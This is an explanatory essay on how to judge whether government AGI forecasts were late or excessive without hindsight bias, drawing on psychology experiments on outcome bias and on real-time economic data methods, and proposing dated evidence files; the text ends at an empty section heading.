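# Judging whether an official AI forecast was late or excessive without hindsight bias

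## What does it mean to call an official AI forecast late or excessive?

An official AI forecast is a statement about the future of artificial intelligence made by a government, a public body or a commission it appointed. In 2016, the White House said general AI was at least decades away. In 2025, the president of the European Commission spoke of AI approaching human reasoning within a year. Some critics accuse governments of noticing advanced AI too late, while others accuse them of accepting the industry's claims uncritically.

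Someone who already knows what happened next can easily call a forecast late or excessive. Testing either accusation is harder because it requires asking what information officials had at the time and whether it supported what they said and did. Doing so requires a few terms from AI research and probability.

### The vocabulary of AI forecasts

Most disputes over official AI forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know*, a CBS News glossary, describes a system at the human level of learning, reasoning and cognitive performance. It adds that Stanford University calls the term "controversial" because people disagree about what human-level intelligence is. If an official forecasts AGI without defining it, nobody can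 check the forecast.

A probability forecast attaches a number and a date to a claim. For example, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, ITU, cites a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts. Nearly 3,000 machine-learning researchers gave "high-level machine intelligence" a 25% chance of arriving by the early 2030s and a 50% chance by 2047. If it has not arrived by 2033, the 25% may still have been reasonable, since the researchers thought non-arrival by then three times as likely as arrival. A phrase such as "decades away" gives no number, so anyone judging it must first decide what probability a reasonable listener would have taken from it.

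A prior is the probability someone assigns to a claim before seeing new evidence. If an official gives AGI by 2035 a 10% chance and then reads about a striking new system, the 10% is the prior. How far the official should move from it depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the news would be if AGI were near than if it were distant.

Much of the evidence concerns the size of AI models. Training compute is the computation developers use to train a model, that is, to adjust it on data until it performs well. A scaling law is a measured regularity by which a model's prediction error falls as its size, data and computation grow. Before paying for a much larger model, developers can use this regularity to estimate roughly how well it will predict. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, calls scaling laws "empirical observations, not natural laws" and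 warns that progress could plateau if compute, data, algorithms, capital or system design reaches a limit. An official may therefore doubt that a trend will last, but needs an argument for giving it no weight at all.

### The two charges

People who accuse governments of lateness say that the trends were public. *The closing window for AI governance*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, states that many policymakers and business leaders underestimate both the size and the likelihood of the changes AI will bring. It also cites a public measurement by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, showing that the length of software tasks agents can finish on their own had doubled every seven months for six years.

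Officials also had warnings from inside the industry. During the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicted human-level AI by 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030". Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reports that officials were meanwhile promoting non-binding commitments to study AI's effect on the environment. It stresses that the warnings came from the people building the systems, who admit they have not worked out how to make them safe.

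Critics who make the opposite charge start from the same fact, that the people giving the warnings are selling the product, but read it the other way. Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, argue that the European Commission repeated the speculation of American technology executives and then wrote it into policy. They point to the Commission's expectation, in its AI Continent plan, that the next generation of models will bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". They also list costs. The Commission expects to spend about €7 million over three years on GPT@EC, its own generative AI project, which runs on cloud contracts that cost nearly €200 million between 2020 and 2024. The EU also wants to triple its data centre capacity within five to seven years.

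The sums are weaker evidence than the quotation. The Commission paid for those cloud services before its president made her 2025 remark, and office staff can want a writing assistant without believing that AGI is near. The data centre target supports the charge better, since its size plausibly depends on how much AI its planners expect.

Company forecasts need discounting, in part because they can be attempts at persuasion as well as estimates. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, acknowledged that he used urgent language partly to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously, as Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports. He may well believe the dates he gives.

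Another complaint combines the two charges. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues in *The AGI Mythology* that talk of a race to AGI gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing AI already affects their citizens. On this view, the same officials expect too much of future systems and do too little about present ones.

### Belief, statement, planning assumption and action

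That last complaint makes sense only if expecting something is different from acting on it, and critics often confuse the two. When they say that a government "knew" or "fell for" something, they may be referring to what officials believed, said in public, adopted as a planning assumption, or did.

Belief is the hardest of these to observe. Ezra Klein, a *New York Times* columnist, opened his podcast episode *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025) by reporting that former White House officials, among others, had been telling him that AGI would arrive during President Trump's term. In a forum thread about the episode, titled *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, one commenter objected that "the government" is too large and diffuse to know anything so complicated, because some teams understand the subject and others would not know where to begin. The objection is sound, so a claim about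 belief has to specify who holds it. Surveys help. For *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology asked national security practitioners what they believe, instead of inferring it from their departments' announcements.

A public statement can be more or less alarming than what officials believe, because a minister may want to rouse people or calm them. It can also differ from a planning assumption, which is something officials tell their departments to prepare for without claiming it will happen, just as a hospital plans for fires it doesn't expect.

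The European Commission relied on this difference when scientists asked its president to withdraw her remark. According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the following year, and that "responsible planning is not guessing the future, it's preparing for different scenarios". That describes a planning assumption well, but it less clearly describes a remark that included a date.

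Expert workshops have recommended planning of this kind. *AI National Security Scenarios* urged governments to prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI within five years. Someone who gives AGI a one-in-ten chance could follow that advice. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported that participants in its own workshop gave widely varying estimates of when AGI would arrive, and that several saw the shortening of expert forecasts as a reason for early precautionary planning.

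Action covers what a government spends, builds, permits and forbids. Klein pressed Ben Buchanan, the top AI adviser in the Biden White House, on why nearly everything the administration had done was voluntary if such a technology was two or three years off. Buchanan answered that someone can consistently read the graph, conclude that something is coming soon, and still lack a 14-point plan for 2027 or 2028. The administration had restricted chip exports, which he thought a good idea in almost any future, and had set up an AI Safety Institute for its successors to use. A commenter on the forum thread disagreed, arguing that officials who grasped the situation would have moved to nationalise or ban the work, and that even a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2028 would be reason enough.

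The commenter infers belief from action. That inference holds only if a drastic step was available that would probably have helped and was worth its downsides, and Buchanan doubted that such a step existed. He may have been wrong, in which case his government acted late, but its forecast could still have been reasonable.

Statements and actions in a single speech can also call for different judgements. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* quotes the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, saying that the world is crossing into "the age of superintelligence". He announced new preparations for serious incidents involving autonomous agents, safety tests on the latest models, and a look at strengthening parts of a cyber security bill. Someone could find the phrase excessive and the measures overdue.

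### Late and excessive

Calling a forecast "late" or "excessive" requires a reference point that later news doesn't change. The evidence file serves this purpose. It is a dated collection of everything relevant that officials had, or could reasonably have obtained, by a given day, including conflicting evidence. The file will usually support a range of probabilities rather than a single one.

A forecast is late if it is below the range that the evidence file supported, and excessive if it is above it. A forecast that is too low is called late because officials who rely on it tend to notice developments after everyone else. A government acts late when it fails to take a step that the range justified, and excessively when it takes a more burdensome step than the range justified.

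A hypothetical case shows how the verdicts can differ. The digital ministry of a small country must estimate how likely it is that AI systems will do most of the work of junior programmers within five years. Its evidence file supports a probability between 20% and 40%.

| | What the ministry does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Its analysts privately settle on 30% | Within the range |
| Public statement | The minister tells parliament that the prospect is "decades away", which listeners take to mean less than 5% | Late |
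| Planning assumption | Every department must prepare for it as one of three scenarios | Reasonable at 20–40% |
| Action | It spends 10 million on a testing laboratory that would save 100 million if the systems arrive | Timely: worth it above 10% |
| Another action | It closes university programming courses at a cost of 600 million, which would save 1,000 million if the systems arrive | Excessive: worth it only above 60% |

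The percentages in the last two rows are the cost divided by the saving. Every value in the range is above 10% and below 60%, so the laboratory is a good buy at either end of the range.

If the systems arrive in year three, newspapers will print "decades away" beside the news, and people will remember the government as inattentive. If the systems still haven't arrived after five years, the same newspapers will add up the cost of closing the courses and say the government fell for hype. Both stories would use true facts, but neither would change an entry in the table, because each entry depends only on what the ministry could have known in the first year.

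### An event without a date

Allan Murphy, who studied weather forecasting, distinguished three ways a forecast can be good in *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy 1993): consistency is the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgement, quality is the match between forecasts and observed events, and value is the benefit to people who use the forecast to make decisions. Weather forecasters can check quality every day because they can observe whether it rained. The invented ministry's question also had an answer, but AGI forecasts are harder to check because there is no agreement on what would count as AGI.

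*GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, sets out four incompatible definitions of AGI. OpenAI defines AGI by economic value, the researcher François Chollet by efficiency in learning, Google DeepMind by a profile of cognitive abilities, and Anthropic by the acceleration of research. Huxiu also notes that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once had a clause that AGI would trigger, and that a fixed term has since replaced it, apparently because even parties with money at stake preferred a calendar date.

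Whether a forecast of AGI was late or excessive depends on the definition of AGI, because different definitions put its arrival years apart. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford declared in a 2023 essay that AGI was already here, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, one of the field's pioneers, thinks today's systems still do not qualify, because a truly intelligent system would not need the whole internet to learn. Musser reports both views in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Ethan Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, uses a deliberately limited definition, an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and concludes that Anthropic's newest model is "almost" there. An official who said in 2024 that AGI was ten years away was therefore late by the 2023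 essay's definition, but may still turn out to have forecast it too early by Bach's.

Without an agreed date, critics tend to judge forecasts by the latest news, which changes quickly. Early in 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was eager to describe AGI as imminent. By August he was calling the term unhelpful, and Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, described an industry that had gone quiet on the subject. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". When a co-creator of AI 2027, a widely read scenario in which AGI arrives that year and soon kills everyone, moved his forecast later, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that "we have been building our world around a fantasy". Anyone judging official forecasts in that mood would have favoured the sceptical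 ones over the alarmed ones.

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. Hassabis, who in December 2025 had put AGI five to ten years away, had by then moved his estimate to 2028 or 2029. The forecasts would now get the opposite verdicts, although what officials knew in 2016 and 2025 has not changed.

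The newer verdict deserves no more trust than the older one. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, a test or a threshold. It also reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. Krishnan's claim had a different fault. *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress* criticizes people for treating AGI as disproven after a remarkably short wait and then making policy as if it were decades away. If AGI fails to arrive this year, that would be good evidence against forecasts for this year but little evidence against forecasts for 2030.

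### Four steps

A fair test of whether a forecast was late or excessive starts by reconstructing the evidence available on the day in question. For the Paris summit, that evidence would include Amodei's warning, METR's early measurements if officials could have obtained them by then, and the arguments of people who thought both were irrelevant. It would exclude Altman's change of mind in August 2025 and everything about Astra.

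The tester then works out the range of probabilities that the file supported for a stated definition of AGI and a stated date. Careful people start from different priors, so the range may be wide. A wide range makes it harder to judge a forecast late or excessive, which is appropriate when the evidence was thin.

The tester then converts the official's words into a probability, or a range of probabilities if the words were vague, and makes the comparison. The tester must also establish whether the words expressed a belief, a public claim or a planning assumption, because an official can reasonably prepare for a 10% possibility but would be wrong to announce it as the likely outcome.

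Judging the action is separate from judging the forecast, and depends on which measures were available at the time, what each would have cost and how much good it would have done. Klein's question to Buchanan is about the action. Answering it requires a list of the measures open to the White House before January 2025, with the cost and likely benefit of each, and neither man offered one in that exchange.

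## How much does knowing the outcome distort the judgement?

Someone who tests an old forecast already knows what happened, so a fair test depends on whether people can set that knowledge aside. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s and have mostly found that people can't do so completely, even when they try.

Hindsight bias makes people who know that something happened think it was more predictable than it was. Outcome bias makes people judge a decision by how it turned out, even when they know what the odds were. A critic who says that anyone could have seen today's AI coming in 2016 may be showing hindsight bias. A critic who accepts that it looked 2% likely at the time, but calls the government reckless only because it happened, is showing outcome bias.

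Poker players use the word "resulting" for treating a good or bad result as proof of a good or bad decision. Annie Duke, a former professional player, spread the term beyond the game. A player who bets everything on an 80% chance of winning will lose one time in five, and an onlooker who calls the bet a mistake because it lost is resulting. Outcome bias may only shift a rating slightly, whereas someone who is resulting judges by the result alone.

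### Judging probabilities after the event

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic experiments on hindsight bias. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as Britain's war with the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, which had four possible endings. One group read only the passage. Each of four other groups also read a final sentence that presented a different ending as fact, so three of these four groups received a false ending. All the students then estimated how probable each ending had been, given the passage.

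These are the averages for the Gurkha war, with 20 students in each group.

| Ending | Students who knew no ending | Students who believed this ending had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran the experiment six times with different events and classes, which gave 24 comparisons of this kind. In all 24, reporting an ending raised the probability students gave it, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Hearing that an ending had happened roughly doubled the odds they gave it (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), and the effect was stronger for endings that had seemed unlikely. Only about 2% of students gave the reported ending a probability of 100%.

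Fischhoff also asked the students how relevant each part of the passage was. The passage mentioned that the British officers became cautious only after serious setbacks. Students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of this detail at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 among those who knew no ending. Knowing the outcome therefore also changes which evidence seems important, which is a problem for anyone deciding what belongs in an evidence file. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote in her study of Pearl Harbor that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear". After a leap in AI, METR's chart of the lengthening software tasks that AI can complete looks like the signal that officials missed, while after a lull the warnings that scaling could hit a limit look just as obvious.

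Telling students to ignore the outcome didn't remove the bias. When Fischhoff instructed 80 other students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, they still rated the reported ending 9.2 points more likely than students who hadn't been told it. Another 94 students guessed how students elsewhere who hadn't known the ending had answered, and the gap was 8.7 points. This second task is closest to judging officials, because the students had to work out how the situation had looked to people who had the same information except the ending.

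People also often misremember their own forecasts once they know the outcome. Shortly before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. They had originally dismissed many events that occurred, but remembered almost none of these mistakes. An official who says in 2026 that she saw the AI boom coming in 2019 may be sincere, but a memo she wrote in 2019 is much better evidence of what she expected.

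### Rating a decision when the odds are known

In Fischhoff's experiments nobody knew the true probability. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) gave people the probability to test whether outcomes would still affect their ratings. In one case, a 55-year-old man has to stop working because of a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The operation succeeds in one version of the case, and the man dies in the other.

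Twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania rated the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in their result, the gap between good and bad outcomes averaged 0.70. Every student saw both versions, and many repeated their first answer from memory, which probably made the gap smaller. When asked afterwards whether outcomes should count, seven of eight students said no, but outcomes had affected their ratings too.

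A patient's death might make people suspect that the physician overlooked something. Baron and Hershey therefore repeated the test with 40 people and gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. If he took the $200, they rated that choice lower when the gamble would have won (9.3) than when it would have lost (15.1). Governments that decide for or against a precaution can expect the same kind of comparison with what would have happened otherwise.

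Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart surgery case with 692 people online, registering their hypotheses in advance so that they couldn't adjust them to fit the results. Each person saw only one version, which is closer to public life, where critics see only one ending. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. This gap is large, at 1.10 times the typical spread of individual answers (a measure called Cohen's d), although it comes from a single scenario. No group read the case without an ending, so we can't separate the credit people gave for success from the blame they gave for failure.

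Only 44 participants said the outcome shouldn't count, and even they rated successful decisions higher (d = 0.64). Most of the others thought it should count. The Pennsylvania students had seen their outcome bias as a mistake, but much of the public may regard judging by results as fair. If a government defends an old forecast by explaining what the odds looked like at the time, its critics may understand the point and still not accept it.

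### A flood that did or didn't happen

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, studied whether to keep paying for protection against something that may never happen, a choice that resembles many choices about AI. Their 76 participants, all Stanford undergraduates, listened to a half-hour recording with slides about a city that has built a drawbridge and must decide whether to employ an operator through the winter, when the river is frozen and boats don't run. Without an operator, ice or debris could jam under the bridge and cause a flood. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood $1 million, so hiring makes sense if the chance of a preventable flood is above 10% a year. That 10% is the action threshold, the probability above which the expected benefit of acting exceeds its cost.

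One group heard the case as a planning meeting, before the city had decided whether to hire an operator. The others heard the same six witnesses at a trial, after the city had declined to hire one and a flood had damaged a bakery. The judge told them to consider only the information available when the city made its decision. In the planning meeting, 6 of 25 participants (24%) wanted the city to hire an operator. In the ordinary version of the trial, 15 of 26 (58%) found the city liable for not hiring one.

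The evidence in the recording seems to favour the city. The river had reached dangerous levels in only five of the previous 60 years, and a flood would usually also need something to block the bridge. However, Kamin and Rachlinski point out that a gap between the groups doesn't by itself prove that the later group is mistaken, since people may also underestimate dangers that haven't happened yet. Likewise, if officials in 2016 and their critics in 2026 disagree about what the evidence of 2016 supported, the officials may have been complacent.

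Participants who found the city liable put the annual chance of a flood at 17.8% on average, hardly more than the 15.9% from those who, asked beforehand, wanted to hire the operator. Kamin and Rachlinski concede that some participants may have chosen a verdict first and then picked a probability on the side of 10% that supported it. If critics of governments do the same, their probability estimates won't reveal how they reached their judgement.

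Officials have faced real trials over uncertain dangers. *Looking Backward and Forward*, *Looking Backward and Forward* (2016)

 recounts how an Italian court in 2012 sentenced a group of scientists and a former government official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public before an earthquake that killed 300 people. The review blames hindsight bias for the verdict. An appeal court cleared the scientists in 2014. Hindsight bias is a plausible part of the explanation, though nobody can rerun the trial without the earthquake.

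### How large the effect is

Many experiments show a moderate hindsight bias. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average d of 0.39. This means the typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, had earlier combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which they called small. It converts to a d of about 0.35, close to the later result. They also found that the effect varies with people's familiarity with the task and can be unusually large for general-knowledge questions. An average over such different tasks is only a rough guide to how people judge AI policy.

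Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021) succeeded with 890 participants (d = 0.60), Pinto (2024) found no significant difference, and Seda and colleagues (2025) concluded that the original has low replicability. The entry gives no sample sizes for the two failures. Chen and colleagues also replicated a related 1977 study with 608 participants (d = 0.40), according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. The failures are a reason to doubt any exact figure, but they don't outweigh the large successful replication and the dozens of studies in the meta-analyses.

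A moderate bias can change the verdict if the case is close enough. The table below assumes that learning an event happened doubles the odds people give it, as it roughly did for Fischhoff's students, and that learning it didn't happen halves them.

| Probability the evidence supported | How it looks if the event happens | How it looks if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 3% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% |
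| 40% | 57% | 25% |

In the invented case of the digital ministry, the evidence supported a 20% to 40% chance that AI would take over most junior programming work, and the ministry's analysts settled on 30%. If AI does take over that work, hindsight will make the range look like 33% to 57%, and the analysts will seem to have been late. If it doesn't, the range will look like 11% to 25%, and the same 30% will seem excessive. Hindsight doesn't change the verdicts on the ministry's spending, because buying the laboratory was justified above 10%, closing the courses was justified only above 60%, and every range in the table lies between those two thresholds.

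The doubling is an illustration, not a correction to apply to real cases. It comes from students who read short passages, and the ratio ranged from 1.2 to 3.5 depending on the ending.

### Advances and disappointments in AI

People who had warned that AGI was near looked foolish after the widely criticised release of GPT-5 in August 2025, but after GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, those who had dismissed the warnings looked negligent.

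Hindsight doesn't work in quite the same way after an advance as it does when AGI fails to arrive. An advance has a date, but the failure of AGI to arrive has none, so a critic has to choose when to declare an alarming forecast wrong. It is easy to do this too early and hard to retract it later. Surprising advances may distort judgement more than expected ones, since Fischhoff found the largest effects for outcomes that had seemed unlikely.

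Successful precautions are also hard to judge because no disaster follows. If the city in the flood experiment had hired the operator and she had raised the bridge in time, residents would have seen the expense but no flood. In one version of the trial, the city's lawyer mocked the idea of hiring someone to "sit in a booth every hour of every day in the winter". Someone could describe an AI testing laboratory in the same way after a few years without an incident, whether or not it had prevented any.

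Mistaking surprises for foreseeable events also makes it harder to learn from them. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) treats the bias as a form of overconfidence, because people who underestimate how much they learned from an event will expect too few surprises in the future. A government that concludes an AI advance was obvious will blame the officials who missed it and may leave its forecasting methods unchanged.

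### When a result is fair evidence

Using outcomes to judge a decision is sometimes rational. Baron and Hershey distinguish what only the decision-maker knew from what the judge knows too. If a judge can't see everything the decision-maker knew, a bad result is a clue to what the judge is missing, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to hide it. This argument applies fairly strongly to governments, which hold classified assessments and private briefings from AI companies.

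How strongly an outcome suggests carelessness depends on the likelihood ratio. Suppose that events a careful department calls 10% likely happen 10% of the time, while events a careless department calls 10% likely happen 30% of the time. A critic thinks there is a 20% chance that a given department is careless. If an event it called 10% likely happens, the critic's suspicion should rise from 20% to about 43%, because the event is three times as probable under carelessness. If the event doesn't happen, the suspicion should fall only to about 16%. A single surprise is a good reason to request the department's papers, but the department was still probably careful.

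Once the critic has read all the papers, the result adds little to what the critic knows about them. It is also not evidence about the forecast's quality if it depended on a discovery that nobody could have anticipated, though it can still improve the next forecast. Baron and Hershey explain this with a deck of cards. Drawing a red card from an unknown deck suggests that the deck contains many red cards, but drawing one from a deck whose contents everyone knows adds no information about it. A long series of forecasts by the same agency is like repeated draws from an unknown deck, so its record is fair evidence about the agency's methods, while one forecast about AGI is like a single draw and provides much less evidence.

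People also use this kind of evidence badly. In another experiment by Baron and Hershey, 111 students read about a classmate who bet on red cards, first from a mystery deck and then from an ordinary deck that was half red, or the other way round. Switching to the ordinary deck was sensible after a loss with the mystery deck, but it was the poorer choice after a win, which suggested that the mystery deck had plenty of red cards. Nevertheless, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the winner bet on their behalf and only one became less willing. For the loser, three became more willing and 12 less.

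Learning from results might also explain part of Fischhoff's findings. A student who isn't sure how to read a passage about a war in Nepal could treat the ending as a clue to the right reading. Fischhoff accepted that people can learn from outcomes in this way when similar events recur, but he doubted that his students were doing this, partly because historians had long complained of the same illusion. His stronger evidence is that students who were trying to answer as if they didn't know the ending gave nearly the same estimates as those who were free to use it. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that outcomes can be evidence of how probable an event was beforehand, and that judges treat this evidence inconsistently.

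### What reduces the bias

Warnings do little to reduce hindsight bias. Kamin and Rachlinski reviewed earlier attempts and report that telling people about the bias, urging them to try harder and rewarding them for unbiased answers all failed. They also tested their own warning in a third version of the flood case, in which the judge reminded participants that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways events could have gone differently. Fourteen of 25 (56%) found the city liable, almost the same share as without the warning. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a reduction of 20 percentage points, but together with the earlier failures it gives little reason to expect warnings to work.

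Making people write has worked better. In the successful studies that Kamin and Rachlinski describe, participants had to state reasons why other outcomes might have occurred or list facts that supported each possible outcome. Substantially restructuring the task also helped in some studies. These methods reduced the bias but did not remove it, and the review gives no figure for the reduction. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which Sezer and colleagues reduced outcome bias by drawing attention to the decision-makers' intentions before asking people to rate the decisions.

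Someone judging an AI forecast can use the writing method before estimating any probability. The judge should write down the reasons that existed at the time for expecting AI progress to stall, if the official was sceptical and a breakthrough followed, or to continue, if the official was alarmed and a disappointing year followed. Using judges who don't know the outcome would remove the bias, but few people able to assess an AI forecast will be unaware of it.

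## How can the evidence available on a given date be reconstructed?

Economists faced this problem when they began evaluating past interest-rate decisions. Kozicki (2004), in *How Do Data Revisions Affect the Evaluation and Conduct of Monetary Policy?*, explains that statisticians keep revising output and price figures as they get more information and improve their methods. Today's figures for 1992 therefore differ from those central bankers had at the time.

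### Interest rates and the figures of the day

In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed a formula for the interest rate that the US Federal Reserve steers:

recommended rate = 1 + 1.5 × inflation + 0.5 × output gap

The output gap is the percentage by which the economy is producing more or less than it can sustain. For 1987 to 1992, the formula came surprisingly close to the rates the Fed had set, and commentators began using it to judge whether a rate had been too high or too low.

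However, Taylor had used figures from January 1993, which were not available when the Fed made its decisions. Orphanides (2001), in *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, recalculated the formula with the estimates the Fed's staff had made at the time. He took them from the Greenbook, a forecast that the staff write before each meeting of the rate-setting committee and that the Fed releases after five years.

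The results were quite different, as Orphanides's 1997 working paper of the same title shows. The output gap averaged −1.25% in the staff's estimates and −0.23% in the figures available in late 1994. With inflation at 3%, for example, the formula would give a rate of 4.9% using the staff's average and 5.4% using the later one. In some quarters the difference between the two rates was much larger, reaching almost two percentage points.

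For 1992, the choice of figures determines whether the Fed's rate was above or below the formula's recommendation. With the revised figures, the rate seemed to have been below it, which some observers explained as help for an economy facing "financial headwinds". With the figures available at the time, the rate was above it throughout the year. The recovery had looked much weaker while it was happening, and the body that dates American recessions didn't announce until December 1992 that the last one had ended in March 1991.

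Orphanides later applied the method to a more serious criticism. Studies using later data had blamed the high inflation of the 1970s on the Fed reacting too weakly to the inflation it expected. In *Monetary Policy Rules, Macroeconomic Stability and Inflation*, Orphanides (2001) instead used the information available to the Fed's policy committee at the time, from 1966 to 1995. He found that policy was broadly similar before and after Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979, with a strong reaction to inflation forecasts in both periods. If he is right, critics should look for the mistake in the estimates officials had, not in how they responded to them.

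AI researchers also correct benchmark scores and revise their estimates of how much computation a model used, so an evidence file should contain each number as it stood on the date being judged, without later corrections. Orphanides also concedes that the staff's forecasts may not match the committee members' own views. Similarly, a briefing paper shows what an office told its minister, which may not be what the minister believed.

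### Setting the question and the search rule

The file needs a question, a definition and a date, and the question should be one that somebody could have asked on that date. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, criticise researchers who write forecasting questions from later news reports. One example is whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked that beforehand, and asking whether officials in 2016 expected a chatbot called ChatGPT would have the same fault. The official's own statement usually provides a better question, such as whether general AI was at least decades away.

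The next step is to write down the search rule before looking for anything. Otherwise, knowing the ending will influence which items seem relevant, as it did for Fischhoff's students. The rule should name the sources, the period, the search terms and the number of items to take from each source. For a file dated autumn 2016 it might require:

- every paper at one named machine-learning conference that year whose abstract mentions general intelligence, plus fifty others drawn at random
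- every story about AI in two named newspapers over the previous six months
- every public forecast about AI made in the previous ten years by anyone who advised the government.

The random papers are included because officials had to pick out the important work from a large amount of unimportant work. This is easy to forget afterwards, as Wohlstetter noted of Pearl Harbor. The ten years of forecasts will include failed ones, which help determine how much weight a new forecast deserved. Search terms also need checking, because they can bring in later knowledge. The transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, so searching the literature of 2016 for its forerunners already relies on hindsight.

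### Sorting by access

Officials can't ignore information they never had, and some failures to find information are more blameworthy than others. The file should therefore group its items by how officials could have learned of them.

| Access | Examples | What proves it | The charge it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials read it | Briefings, papers cited in a government report | Footnotes, minutes, emails | They ignored what they had |
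| Anyone could read it | Research papers, news, surveys, company announcements | A dated copy | They didn't look |
| They could have had it by asking | Unpublished test results, researchers' private estimates | Proof that it existed and that its owner would probably have shared it | They didn't ask |

The last row is the easiest to abuse, because after a breakthrough a reviewer can always find a laboratory that, in hindsight, officials should have called. An item belongs there only if officials had a reason at the time to ask about it.

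Suppose the analysts at the invented digital ministry had read only briefings that supported a 10% to 20% chance that AI would do most junior programming work, while the whole file supported 20% to 40%. An estimate of 15% would be late, even though the analysts had reasoned well from what they read. The ministry's mistake would be in how it gathered information, so replacing the analysts wouldn't fix it.

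The Fed releases its internal forecasts on a schedule, but few other institutions do. Footnotes, witness lists and registers of meetings show part of what officials relied on. Freedom-of-information laws let outsiders request the briefings and emails behind a statement. One such disclosure concerned the sources for the European Commission president's 2025 remark about human reasoning. These documents show what reached an office but rarely prove that anyone read it. Governments can withhold security assessments, so a gap in the released papers is weak evidence that officials had no warning.

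Dated surveys and forecasts show what informed outsiders believed. The file should include the full range of answers, not just the median, because officials may also need to plan for the earliest dates. It should also record when officials could have seen each survey. If researchers answer in the autumn and the organisers publish in January, the results belong in January's file, or in the third row of the autumn file if officials could have asked for them early. Forecasting websites provide daily estimates from large groups, although Paleka and colleagues note that the sites' questions tend to be those that interest competitive forecasters.

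Someone other than the compiler should check any summaries written for the file for hindsight in the wording. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of phrases that can bias readers of news, lists useful examples, including "anyone could have seen this coming", "they should have known", and citing early warnings without the doubts that surrounded them.

### Searching the past with today's tools

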